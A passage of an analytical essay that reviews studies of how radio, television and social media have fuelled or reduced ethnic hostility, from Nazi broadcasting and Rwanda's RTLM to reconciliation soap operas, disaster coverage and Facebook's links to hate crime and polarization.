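Adena and colleagues also measured hostility toward Jews in the later 1930s. They counted antisemitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, and Jews whom the authorities deported before 1942, often after a neighbor had denounced them. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. For an average town, that is two or three deportations more than the usual 12 or so, and less than half a letter more than the usual two or so. Radio had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November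 1938, but party officials had organized those.

Radio's effect differed widely between towns. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns massacred the local Jews, whom they blamed for the plague. In towns with a massacre, radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In towns that had Jewish residents at the time but no massacre, a stronger radio signal was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners there recognized the propaganda as false and thought worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

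If that is right, hate radio does more than create common knowledge. A broadcast assuring people that others would join them, or that the police wouldn't intervene, might have no effect in a tolerant town, but it shouldn't make the town more tolerant. At least some listeners must have changed their own views, becoming either more or less tolerant.

The findings on antisemitism are less secure than those on voting. They come from comparing different towns at one time, instead of following the same places as the message changed. Much of Germany is too flat for hills to separate listeners from non-listeners, so the comparison relies partly on distance from transmitters, which stood in or near big cities. Deportations are also a poor guide to what neighbors did. In October 1940 officials deported nearly all the Jews of Baden within two days, whether or not anyone had denounced them. The researchers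 reduce this problem by comparing towns within the same region, but can't remove it everywhere.

### A priest in Michigan and a station across the border

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, drew about 30 million radio listeners a week in the 1930s. He mixed economic populism with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first but was attacking him by the 1936 election. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used differences in signal strength caused by terrain and found that Roosevelt did worse in places more exposed to Coughlin's broadcasts, with a larger effect among Catholics. One standard deviation more exposure lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points, according to ScienceNews' *Tianyi Wang*, but he still won 61 percent of the national vote.

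In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang said that Coughlin persuaded about 28 percent of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, compared with 6 to 20 percent in typical studies of news media. Coughlin was much worse at winning votes for the candidate he backed, William Lemke, who got about 2 percent.

Places with more exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts were also more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, and people there bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. Some of Coughlin's followers beat up Jews in Boston and New York. But we can't tell from votes or bond sales whether his broadcasts caused those attacks, and he became openly antisemitic mainly after the 1936 election.

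*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) studied Croatian villages near Serbia about a decade after the 1991 to 1995 war between Serbs and Croats in Croatia. Some of these villages could receive Serbian public radio. Its programs were made for Serbs in Serbia and, unlike Coughlin's, weren't meant to turn these listeners against anyone. Croats listened mostly to the nonpolitical ones. Even so, villages that could receive the station gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists and had more graffiti insulting Serbs than villages that couldn't.

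Villages with good reception may also have been closer to Serbia or have suffered more in the war, and either could explain the hostility. The researchers therefore ran a laboratory experiment, in which exposure to Serbian radio also increased anti-Serbian feeling among Croats. This makes it more likely that radio was the cause in the villages. However, feelings produced in a laboratory may not last, and offensive graffiti is much less serious than killing.

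The Croatian listeners often heard the other side but had no chance to answer it or work with it. The same was true of the train passengers who became more prejudiced after overhearing strangers speak Spanish. The view that people like each other better once they can hear each other has to account for both results.

### A hundred days in Rwanda

In April 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians murdered at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hard-liners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged its listeners to kill them. Its presenters sometimes named people and told listeners where to find them. The station also broadcast music, gossip and call-in shows, and it was very popular.

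Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate how many people RTLM drew into the killing. The study covers 1,065 villages and compares those in the same commune, a local district. RTLM reached about a fifth of the average village's area, but reception varied widely between neighboring villages. Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by counting the people whom village courts later prosecuted. About 77,000 were prosecuted for organized violence, mostly in militias, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals.

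In villages where RTLM reception was one standard deviation better, courts prosecuted 12 to 13 percent more people. Better reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, had no such effect. Radio Rwanda carried much less incitement, so the violence seems to have depended on what RTLM broadcast and not just on access to radio.

Militia violence was also higher in villages within ten kilometers of places with RTLM reception, even if the villages had none themselves. One killer told an interviewer that militiamen drove in from surrounding areas to lead the bigger operations, which would produce this pattern. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover in killings by people outside the militias.

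Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 prosecutions to RTLM, or 10 percent of all prosecutions. About 22,000 of these were for militia violence, which is 29 percent of all militia prosecutions. Only 6,000 of those 22,000 people took part because their own village had reception, and the other 16,000 are spillovers from other villages. The spillover estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be a quarter as large, which alone would reduce the 51,000 to roughly 40,000.

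Prosecutions are also a rough count of killers. Where RTLM led to more deaths, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, which would make the estimate too low. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott used a household survey from 1999–2000 and found that mothers in villages with better reception had lost more of their children, especially sons. He suggests that RTLM may have caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, but there are no reliable death counts for each village, so he had to assume that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

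### Did the killers need a radio?

The political scientist Scott Straus argues in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that the radio station RTLM could not have been the engine of the Rwandan genocide, though many journalists have described it that way. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, wrote that radio there was "akin to the voice of God". Straus points out that people killed Tutsis in almost every part of the country, but RTLM probably didn't reach large parts of the north and south. He also drew four possible maps of the station's range and compared them with the dates when killing began in about two-thirds of the communes, but none of the maps matched the dates well.

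There is also little evidence of direct orders over the air. The international tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed about ten cases in which attackers went after people or places that RTLM had named. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a tiny share of the attacks.

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Gordon Danning, 2018) reviews other evidence on timing and recruitment. RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the victims were dead. Most of the 210 confessed perpetrators Straus interviewed said local people had recruited them. In the commune of Maraba, killing began nearly two weeks after the assassination that set off the genocide, and only a day after Rwanda's new president visited. Within four days, most of Maraba's Tutsis were dead. Maraba had poor radio reception, so the organizers could evidently get people to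 kill without RTLM.

These facts rule out RTLM as the main cause of the genocide, but they are compatible with an effect on one participant in ten. Straus concludes that the station had a "marginal but real impact", especially in and around the capital, Kigali. His timing test is about when the killing began, while Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates are about how many people joined in.

A radio technician told the tribunal that RTLM had a 100-watt transmitter in Kigali and a weaker one on Mount Muhe, in the west. But Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from Rwanda's broadcasting agency, puts the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, many villages that Yanagizawa-Drott counts as covered may not have received the station.

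Danning also objects that radio reception in a village does not measure how much its residents heard. In other African countries, men often carried portable radios to work, and many Rwandans farmed on slopes, where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. A third of Rwandan households owned a radio in 1991, but only about a fifth of the population lived in areas with a predicted signal on Yanagizawa-Drott's map. Villages may therefore have differed much less in what they heard than in their predicted reception.

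That would normally make Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate too low, as it does in the ridge example when lowlanders repeat the broadcasts to their relatives. The estimate would be too high only if the map's errors were related to something else that encouraged killing. Danning suggests that the shape of the hills may have affected both the predicted signal and where people lived, but gives no evidence that the hills also made people more violent.

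Danning's prediction test is harder to dismiss. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model to some villages and used it to predict prosecutions in others. The predictions were just as good when the model left out radio reception. This counts against the claim that radio caused violence, but prosecutions varied so much from village to village, for so many reasons, that a factor responsible for a tenth of them might not noticeably improve the predictions.

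The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm also found no relationship between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared whole communes, though she had earlier found that killing began sooner in communes with better coverage. Comparing communes loses the main advantage of using differences in reception caused by hills. RTLM's signal was strongest in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived and where the rebel army that ended the genocide arrived first, so a comparison across the country could easily hide an effect.

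RTLM probably added tens of thousands of participants to the genocide, but the organizers could probably have carried it out without the station. The exact figure of 51,000 is much less certain.

### Who controls the transmitter

The German results show that radio can hinder an extremist party as well as help it, depending on who controls the broadcasts. Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can protect a fragile democracy. But the Weimar government's control of radio also later helped Hitler. In the second half of 1932, the government placed the regional stations under the Interior Ministry and ordered them to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler took over this national propaganda system when he came to office a few months later.

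American radio stations were privately owned, and Coughlin had to find ones willing to carry him. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code that discouraged stations from selling time to controversial speakers, and he was off the air by 1940. RTLM was also officially private, but after April 1994 it broadcast on behalf of a government that was organizing the killing. Its listeners had good reason to believe that nobody would punish them for murder, and that they might be killed if they refused to take part.

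The audience's existing hostility also mattered. Nazi radio had its largest effects in places with a long history of antisemitism, and the Croats and Rwandans who heard hostile broadcasts had recently lived through wars. In Rwanda, RTLM's effect was roughly half as large in communes where primary schooling was one standard deviation more common. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this is because people who could read had access to newspapers with other views. Ordinary civilians also responded less to the broadcasts where Tutsis were a larger share of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier.

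Governments had tried to limit hostile broadcasting long before RTLM. In September 1936, delegates at a League of Nations conference in Geneva signed a treaty on *the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. Its members promised to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited war, encouraged unrest in another member state, or spread harmful statements about other countries that the broadcaster knew or should have known were false. But according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936), Italy left the conference the day before the signing, Hungary did not sign, and the Soviet Union signed with reservations. A British delegate called the treaty a first step.

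The treaty came into force in April 1938 but had no way to punish states that broke it. Only 22 states joined in its early years, and Germany, Italy and Japan were not among them. Communist governments began joining in the 1960s, and several Western countries, including Britain and France, withdrew in the 1980s. The treaty never formally lapsed, and a United Nations notice (1990) shows that Mongolia was still revising the terms of its membership that year.

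The treaty mainly addressed harm to other countries, so a government could incite its own people against their neighbors without clearly breaking it. It also would not easily have covered Serbian programs that offended Croats but were not meant for them.

In 1994 Dallaire asked for outside help to jam RTLM. The U.S. Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and officials objected that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech. The United States did not jam the station, and it kept broadcasting until the rebels won in July. Jamming would not necessarily have kept all 51,000 people from taking part, because the organizers might have moved their appeals to Radio Rwanda. Other broadcasters have since tried to answer hostile messages instead of blocking them, with radio dramas about reconciliation and appeals to fighters to defect.

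## Can broadcasts reduce prejudice and end fighting?

In 2004, ten years after the genocide, Rwandan radio began to air *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a soap opera about two villages that quarrel over land. The charity LaBenevolencija produced it. In the story, the government favors one village, relations break down, and people from the other village attack it. The villages stand for Hutus and Tutsis, whom the writers could not name because of censorship. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

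*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested *Musekeweya* on 480 adults in 12 communities. Paluck matched the communities in pairs and chose one of each pair at random to hear the drama. The other heard a drama about reproductive health and AIDS. Once a month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo and drinks to each community and played four 20-minute episodes to the group. Sixty-nine percent of the participants said they had lost relatives in the genocide.

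The drama taught that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it, and that marriage between groups helps keep the peace. After a year, its listeners were no more likely to agree than the health program's listeners. Agreement about intermarriage had little room to rise, because both groups already averaged about 3.6 on a four-point scale. Agreement about bystanders had more room, but many participants remembered standing unarmed in front of armed killers and didn't think they had shared the blame.

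*Musekeweya* changed listeners' sense of how people do or should behave. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40 percent chance after hearing the drama. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and that it isn't naive to trust. They reported slightly more empathy for prisoners, survivors, the poor and political leaders. But they saw just as much mistrust in their own communities as listeners to the health program did.

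At the farewell party, Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes, and quietly recorded how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing everything to the local official, and the rest agreed. Across the six health groups, people voiced one dissenting opinion and made one comment about the group's ability to cooperate, compared with seven of each in the six *Musekeweya* groups.

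These numbers are small, and deciding who keeps a stereo is very different from protecting a neighbor. The pattern was the same in communities with only one ethnic group, so it is better evidence about deference to officials than about prejudice. Deference still matters, and J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, notes that people often describe societies where genocides occur as unusually deferential to authority. Listening together may also have been essential to the result, because each listener heard the neighbors cheer for the young couple, and Chwe thinks common knowledge forms this way.

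### Encouraging people to talk

Paluck suspected that conversation among listeners had helped, so she tested its effect separately in eastern Congo, where armed groups were still fighting. In *Is it better not to talk?* (2010), stations in every broadcast region aired a soap opera about conflict. In a randomly chosen half of the regions, they also aired a talk show that urged listeners to discuss the issues and consider other groups' points of view.

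After a year, the talk-show listeners discussed more, but they were also less tolerant, more mindful of grievances, and less likely to help community members they disliked. The economist Blattman, describing an early version of the results, says they gave less food aid across ethnic lines and were more inclined to think violence useful in politics, although some of their attitudes toward democracy improved. He also asks whether a different host would have changed the result, which can't be determined from a study of one talk show.

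Paluck's main explanation is group polarization. People who already lean the same way tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other, because they hear new arguments for their own side and few against it. Another possibility is that imagining the other side's view reminds people of what that side accuses them of. Vorauer and Sasaki found something like this in Canada, where white participants who expected to be blamed for the hardships of Native Canadians reacted badly to taking the perspective of a Native woman in a documentary. The Rwandan listeners had also talked to each other, but they discussed fictional villages and lived in a country that effectively prohibits open argument about ethnicity.

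The experiment does not separate these explanations. Nor does it show that the soap opera failed, since both halves of the region heard it.

Later tests used a quicker method. In *Priming effects of a reconciliation radio drama on historical perspective taking*, 842 Rwandans listened to a recorded questionnaire read by either a main character from a radio drama or an unknown actor. Those who heard the character expressed less mistrust of the other group and were less inclined to insist that their own group had suffered more. *Do mass media interventions effectively promote peace in contexts of ongoing violence?* reports mixed results from a similar test with 1,522 people in eastern Congo. This method can show the thoughts a familiar voice prompts for a few minutes, but not the effects of years of listening.

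### Soap operas from the city

Commercial television may change norms even when its programs aren't made for that purpose. In *The Power of TV* (2009), the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed women in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during those years, and its popular serials showed city women with more education and freedom than most viewers had. After cable arrived, women in those villages became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and more likely to report having a say in household decisions. Jensen and Oster estimated that within two years cable closed 45 to 70 percent of the gap in attitudes between rural and urban areas.

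That is a very large effect for entertainment. Cable companies may have chosen villages that were already changing, though Jensen and Oster found no sign that attitudes had begun to shift before cable came. Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones later reanalyzed the data and questioned whether it could support such strong conclusions, partly because of how the study had combined survey answers into measures such as autonomy. Women who watched city serials may also have learned what answers an educated interviewer would like to hear. Even if fewer women said that beatings were acceptable, the beatings may not have become rarer.

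### Unity by order

People in Rwanda have stronger reasons to give the answers expected of them. Since the genocide, President Paul Kagame's government has used the state-run Radio Rwanda to promote the idea that there are no longer Hutus or Tutsis, only Rwandans. Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, tested 438 farmers from 52 villages, some of which could not receive the station because of the hills. The government typically forbids researchers to ask about ethnicity, so Blouin and Mukand identified Tutsis by their eligibility for a fund for genocide survivors.

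In one test, participants looked at photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men while a researcher read out a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. Participants later matched statements to faces and earned money for each correct answer. Someone who thinks of the men as Hutus and Tutsis will tend to confuse one Tutsi with another. Random guessing would put about 42 percent of errors within the same ethnic group, but the average was 86 percent. The share was 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages that received Radio Rwanda, but even there roughly 80 percent of errors stayed within one group, so participants still largely grouped the men by ethnicity.

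Participants in those villages were also 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a partner from the other group for a shared task. When they could privately entrust money to someone from the other group, they offered 47 percent more.

Critics such as the political scientist Susan Thomson argue that Rwandans only pretend to be reconciled because they fear the government. To test this, Blouin and Mukand had some participants make their offers in public. In villages without the station, public offers were over 25 percent higher than private ones, which suggests that people there were pretending. In villages with the station, public and private offers were about the same. The memory test is also hard to fake, since few people would know which mistakes to make. Still, the government had approved the research, and the researchers chose participants from lists supplied by village political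 representatives. People who heard official radio every day may have been more careful than others, even when told that their offers were private.

If the change is real, it happened under a repressive government, which complicates the hope that communication makes people more tolerant. The government that promotes unity also keeps informants in the villages and jails people for "genocide ideology", an offense so broad that it includes laughing at someone's misfortune. Private stations mostly avoid politics. The message of unity also helps a government led by members of the Tutsi minority, because people who may not mention ethnicity can't easily complain about which group holds power. The message promotes national unity, and any drop in hostility among Rwandans has not brought peace with their neighbors. United Nations experts have repeatedly reported that Rwanda's army supported rebels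 in eastern Congo.

### "Come home"

Radio has a better record of persuading individual fighters to stop. The Lord's Resistance Army is a rebel group that began in northern Uganda and has been led by Joseph Kony since the late 1980s. It relied heavily on abducted children. In 2000 Uganda offered an amnesty to anyone who left the group, but many were afraid to go home. Two local stations began broadcasting appeals from parents, who promised forgiveness, and from former fighters, who said they were safe and explained how to surrender.

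After a military offensive in 2008 scattered the rebels across Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, the United Nations and charities built and expanded radio stations there to carry the same messages. In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) measured the messages' effect using differences in reception caused by hills and the dates when stations began broadcasting them. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Rebel radio* (2020), the messages prevented about 1,151 deaths between 2008 and 2015 and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned, or 14 percent. That share is close to the 10 percent of Rwandan prosecutions that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM.

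The totals are uncertain and evidently depend on choices in the analysis. An earlier draft by Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018) put them at more than 2,200 deaths and 520 returnees. The draft also found that a little messaging had almost no effect, while more than an hour a day reduced deaths by nearly 15 percent. The rebels looted more as their numbers fell, apparently to survive, and the messaging had no clear effect on abductions.

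A false promise of safety is as easy to broadcast as a true one, so in Fearon's model the promise alone should not persuade a fighter. The voice of a former comrade is harder to dismiss, because it shows that at least one deserter survived. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that messages worked best when they targeted particular commanders. It adds that recent escapees said they had preferred to surrender to American troops because they feared the Ugandan authorities, so the broadcasts had evidently not made them trust every part of the offer.

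The messages also did not reconcile the two sides. *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* notes that the stations worked with military forces, and the messages reduced killing by shrinking one army while others pursued it. Fighters' prospects at home may also have mattered. The messages worked better when cotton prices were high but worse when peanut prices were high, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

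### Disasters on the evening news

Other broadcasts ask people to help strangers they have no quarrel with. In May 1999 a storm reportedly killed 278 people in India. On the same day, a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the U.S. government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Two days after that coverage, the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

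In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 to test whether news coverage affected U.S. relief decisions. The networks covered about 10 percent of the disasters, and the government's disaster office sent relief to about 20 percent. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so the researchers used two instrumental variables: the Olympics, which take time from other stories in fixed-length news programs, and a measure of how much time the top three stories took each day. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Games or with other big news. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

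A war or a terrorist attack could distract officials as well as journalists, but a swimming final probably wouldn't keep an ambassador from noticing a flood. The study doesn't show whether coverage made the public care more, since politicians may have just wanted credit for helping. The initial grants were small, at most $25,000 for most of the period, though a declaration often led to more aid.

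News coverage of disasters does not closely match need. To have the same chance of appearing on the news, a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa had to kill about 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe. The internet has not removed this bias. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires still get more attention abroad than floods and droughts.

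### Ethiopia, 1984

On October 23, 1984, the BBC broadcast a report by Michael Buerk on the famine in northern Ethiopia. The famine had been spreading for more than a year, and charities had been asking for help. Mohamed Amin's film showed thousands of starving people on a plain at Korem, and more than 400 stations around the world later showed it. The singer Bob Geldof saw the report and organized a charity record, which raised about £8 million, and then the Live Aid concerts of July 1985. The next day, newspapers put the concerts' donations at £40 million to £50 million, and later estimates are around £150 million.

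Few broadcasts have led so many people to donate to save strangers' lives, but the money went to a country in a civil war. Ethiopia's military government used food to draw hungry people into a program that moved about 600,000 of them from the north, where rebels were strong, to the south. Tens of thousands died, and when the French branch of Doctors Without Borders objected in public, the government expelled it. The writer Alex de Waal argued that relief prolonged the suffering as well as easing it, because it helped the government keep fighting.

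The rebels also needed food and money. In 2010 a BBC program reported a former rebel's claim that his movement had spent nearly all of $100 million in relief on weapons and politics. Geldof's Band Aid Trust complained, and the BBC apologized for giving the impression, without evidence, that the trust's money had bought arms. The apology didn't settle how much aid from other donors the rebels had diverted. Several hundred thousand people died in the famine. Aid certainly kept others alive, but nobody has a reliable count of how many lives it saved or how many people died because the war lasted longer.

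### How large and how lasting?

In the randomized trial in Rwanda, *Musekeweya* had modest effects. Where it clearly changed norms or empathy, the shift was about 0.14 to 0.29 standard deviations. Blouin and Mukand's estimates range from about 0.35 for trust reported in a survey to 1.13 for private offers of money. People in their study may have heard Radio Rwanda for years, rather than the 16 hours in the trial, which could explain a larger effect. But Blouin and Mukand did not assign villages at random, and 1.13 is more than ten times the usual size for media effects, so some of it probably reflects other differences between the villages.

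None of these studies shows what happens to listeners years after a program ends. Paluck measured effects at the end of a year of listening, Jensen and Oster had three years of data, and Blouin and Mukand tested people once, while the station was still on the air. Armand and colleagues covered eight years, but they tracked attacks and returns by place and did not follow the people who came home. Larson and Lewis (2024), who studied attitudes toward refugees in four Ugandan villages, argue that whether an effect lasts may depend on what people say to one another afterwards. The Congo talk show is a reason not to assume that such conversations help.

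Longer studies are expensive, and it is hard to keep a popular program from half the population. Paluck had promised the health listeners tapes of every *Musekeweya* episode at the end of the year so that they would not tune in. Once she handed over the tapes, she no longer had an unexposed group for comparison.

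## Have social media increased polarization and hate crime?

Users write most of the posts on Facebook, X (called Twitter until 2023) and similar sites, and each user sees a different selection, whereas a radio station sends every listener the same program. People who hate a minority can find each other on these sites, like the scattered enthusiasts in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model. They may also come across ordinary members of that minority, whom they would never meet in their own town.

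Critics blame social media for hatred of minorities, dislike of political opponents and distrust of government. These are separate charges, since a voter can despise the other party's supporters without disliking any ethnic group. Distrust of government can also be justified, as when people learn that their government takes bribes.

### Attacks on refugees

About a million refugees came to Germany in 2015 and 2016. Between January 2015 and early 2017, two nonprofit groups recorded 3,335 incidents against refugees, including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tested whether Facebook had contributed. They counted each week's posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party that let anyone post there. They also estimated what share of each town's residents had been active on the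 page.

In weeks with many posts about refugees on the AfD's Facebook page, attacks on refugees increased more in towns where more people used the page. In a town with use one standard deviation higher, the increase from a quiet week to a busy one was larger by about 35 percent of the average rate of attacks. The AfD's vote share did not explain this. The pattern also appeared when Müller and Schwarz measured Facebook use by counting local users of Nutella's page.

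News about refugees could have prompted both the posts and the attacks. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at eight nationwide Facebook outages and 313 severe local internet outages. The link between posts and attacks disappeared during both kinds of outage, and attacks were about 70 percent less common in towns that had lost internet access.

This is a clever test, but the local outages provide very little data. The average town had one attack about every 150 weeks, so 313 outage weeks in average towns would have included only about two attacks even if the outages had no effect. The nationwide outages cover many more attacks, but Facebook outages usually last minutes or hours, so it is surprising that they would cancel the effect of a whole week's posts.

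Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, raise another possibility, that hateful posts affect when people attack but not how many attacks take place. Someone who already means to burn down a refugee shelter may do it in a week when many people online are angry about refugees. Müller and Schwarz themselves say that social media does not cause these crimes "out of thin air" but spreads hatred that has other sources.

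A lasting change in what people see online is a better test of whether social media increases hate crime than an outage, because attackers can't wait for it to end. In 2017 Germany passed a law that threatened social media companies with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to delete obviously illegal posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced hate crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Attacks were already falling across Germany by then, so the result depends on the assumption that, without the law, attacks in these towns would have followed the same trend as elsewhere.

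Müller and Schwarz found a similar pattern in the United States, according to an American Economic Association summary. Anti-Muslim hate crimes increased more in counties with heavy Twitter use, but only after Donald Trump began his first presidential campaign, when Twitter had already been popular for years. As with RTLM and Radio Rwanda, the effect seems to have depended on what prominent people were saying as well as on access to the medium.

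### A network that began with one student's classmates

Bursztyn and colleagues studied a longer period in Russia. In October 2006 Pavel Durov, a student at Saint Petersburg State University, launched VKontakte (VK), the Russian equivalent of Facebook. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, and the students who joined then brought in friends and relatives from their home cities. Years later, cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's time still had more VK users. The researchers therefore used the number of these students from each city as an instrumental variable for VK use. They controlled for how many students had gone there a few years earlier or later, because cities that regularly send students to Saint Petersburg may differ from others in other ways.

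They then compared hate crimes in 625 cities from 2007 to 2015. They measured how nationalist each city had been before VK existed by its 2003 vote for Rodina ("Motherland"), an openly nationalist party. Ten percent more VK users led to about 22 percent more hate crimes where Rodina had done best, but VK had no clear effect where Rodina had done worst. Nazi radio likewise had its largest effects in towns with a history of massacring Jews. In Russia, the pattern was stronger for crimes with several attackers, as one would expect if VK helped attackers find each other.

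Recorded hate crime in Russia fell while VK grew, so VK didn't set off a national wave of violence. At most, it made hate crime fall less in nationalist cities than it otherwise would have.

The researchers also measured prejudice, using a method that lets people admit to it without anyone knowing. In 2018 they asked 4,447 people in 124 cities how many statements on a list they agreed with. Half the people saw four harmless statements. The other half saw the same four plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The difference between the two groups' average counts implied that about 38 percent agreed with the extra statement. When asked directly, 33 percent agreed.

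By this indirect measure, people in cities with more VK users were more prejudiced. They were not more likely to admit it when asked directly, so an ordinary survey would have missed the change. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that social media strengthens opinions on both sides, so xenophobes have more reason to fear what others will think of them.

But the estimated size of this effect is not believable, although its direction is more credible. According to the study, a 10 percent increase in VK users raised the share of prejudiced people by 9.5 percentage points. At that rate, doubling the number of users would add about 66 points to the 38 percent who already agreed, bringing the total above 100 percent.

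### A week without Facebook in Bosnia

If social media spreads hatred of minorities, people who stop using it should become more tolerant. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. The researchers asked about half of 556 Facebook users, chosen at random, to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019. That week included the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosniak men and boys in 1995. People in Bosnia argue about the war most around this anniversary.

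People who left Facebook thought worse of other ethnic groups, although the researchers had predicted they would think better of them. The effect was concentrated in places where almost everyone belonged to one ethnic group. People there rarely meet members of other groups, so they may have seen them most often on Facebook, in the everyday posts of friends of friends. In *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization*, a statement from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Asimovic said that leaving social media is no panacea, especially where people have few chances for good contact offline.

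Other explanations are possible. People who left Facebook may have followed the anniversary on television instead, and Bosnian politicians often talk about the war in more divisive terms than ordinary people do. The researchers also had not planned to compare mixed and unmixed places, which makes that result less certain. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker's *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* (2023) reports that the same experiment in Cyprus showed no clear overall effect. In one of the two years studied, however, the effect again depended on how mixed people's offline networks were.

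The Bosnian result differs from that of the train station experiment, in which hearing strangers speak Spanish made passengers more prejudiced. On Facebook, people can answer each other, and they see birthdays and holidays as well as arguments. But the Bosnian study measured only what users lose by leaving the site for a week, so it doesn't show whether Bosnia would be more or less tolerant if Facebook had never existed.

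### Leaving Facebook before an election

Most research on political opponents comes from the United States. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a random group of users to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the congressional elections. Leaving reduced users' knowledge of the news by 0.19 standard deviations and the polarization of their policy opinions by about 0.16. Affective polarization, the dislike of the other side's supporters, fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance.

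A much larger study before the 2020 presidential election did not find even the effect on policy opinions. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random subset of each group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online. People who left Facebook also knew less about general news and may have become less likely to believe false stories. The effects on polarization were close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

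The two elections were different. By late 2020 Americans were hearing about politics almost everywhere, so someone who left Facebook that October could hardly have avoided the campaign.

### What the feed shows first

Social media sites originally showed users posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most now use a ranking algorithm, software that predicts which posts each user will respond to and shows those first. It often adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Many critics suspect that when people respond to posts attacking the other party, the software shows them more of these posts, and they respond to those too.

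In another of the 2020 studies, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the sites and saw more political posts and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil ones. But their political attitudes and polarization did not change measurably. In a companion experiment, researchers cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and this made no measurable difference either. Meta was taking emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed may have been calmer than usual, and switching away from it may have mattered less.

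These experiments changed many things at once, or changed whose posts people saw without changing how hostile the posts were. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted hostile posts directly, without needing the company's help. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. They used a language model to check each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines, and to flag posts with at least four. The flagged posts made up about 11 percent of what participants had been seeing.

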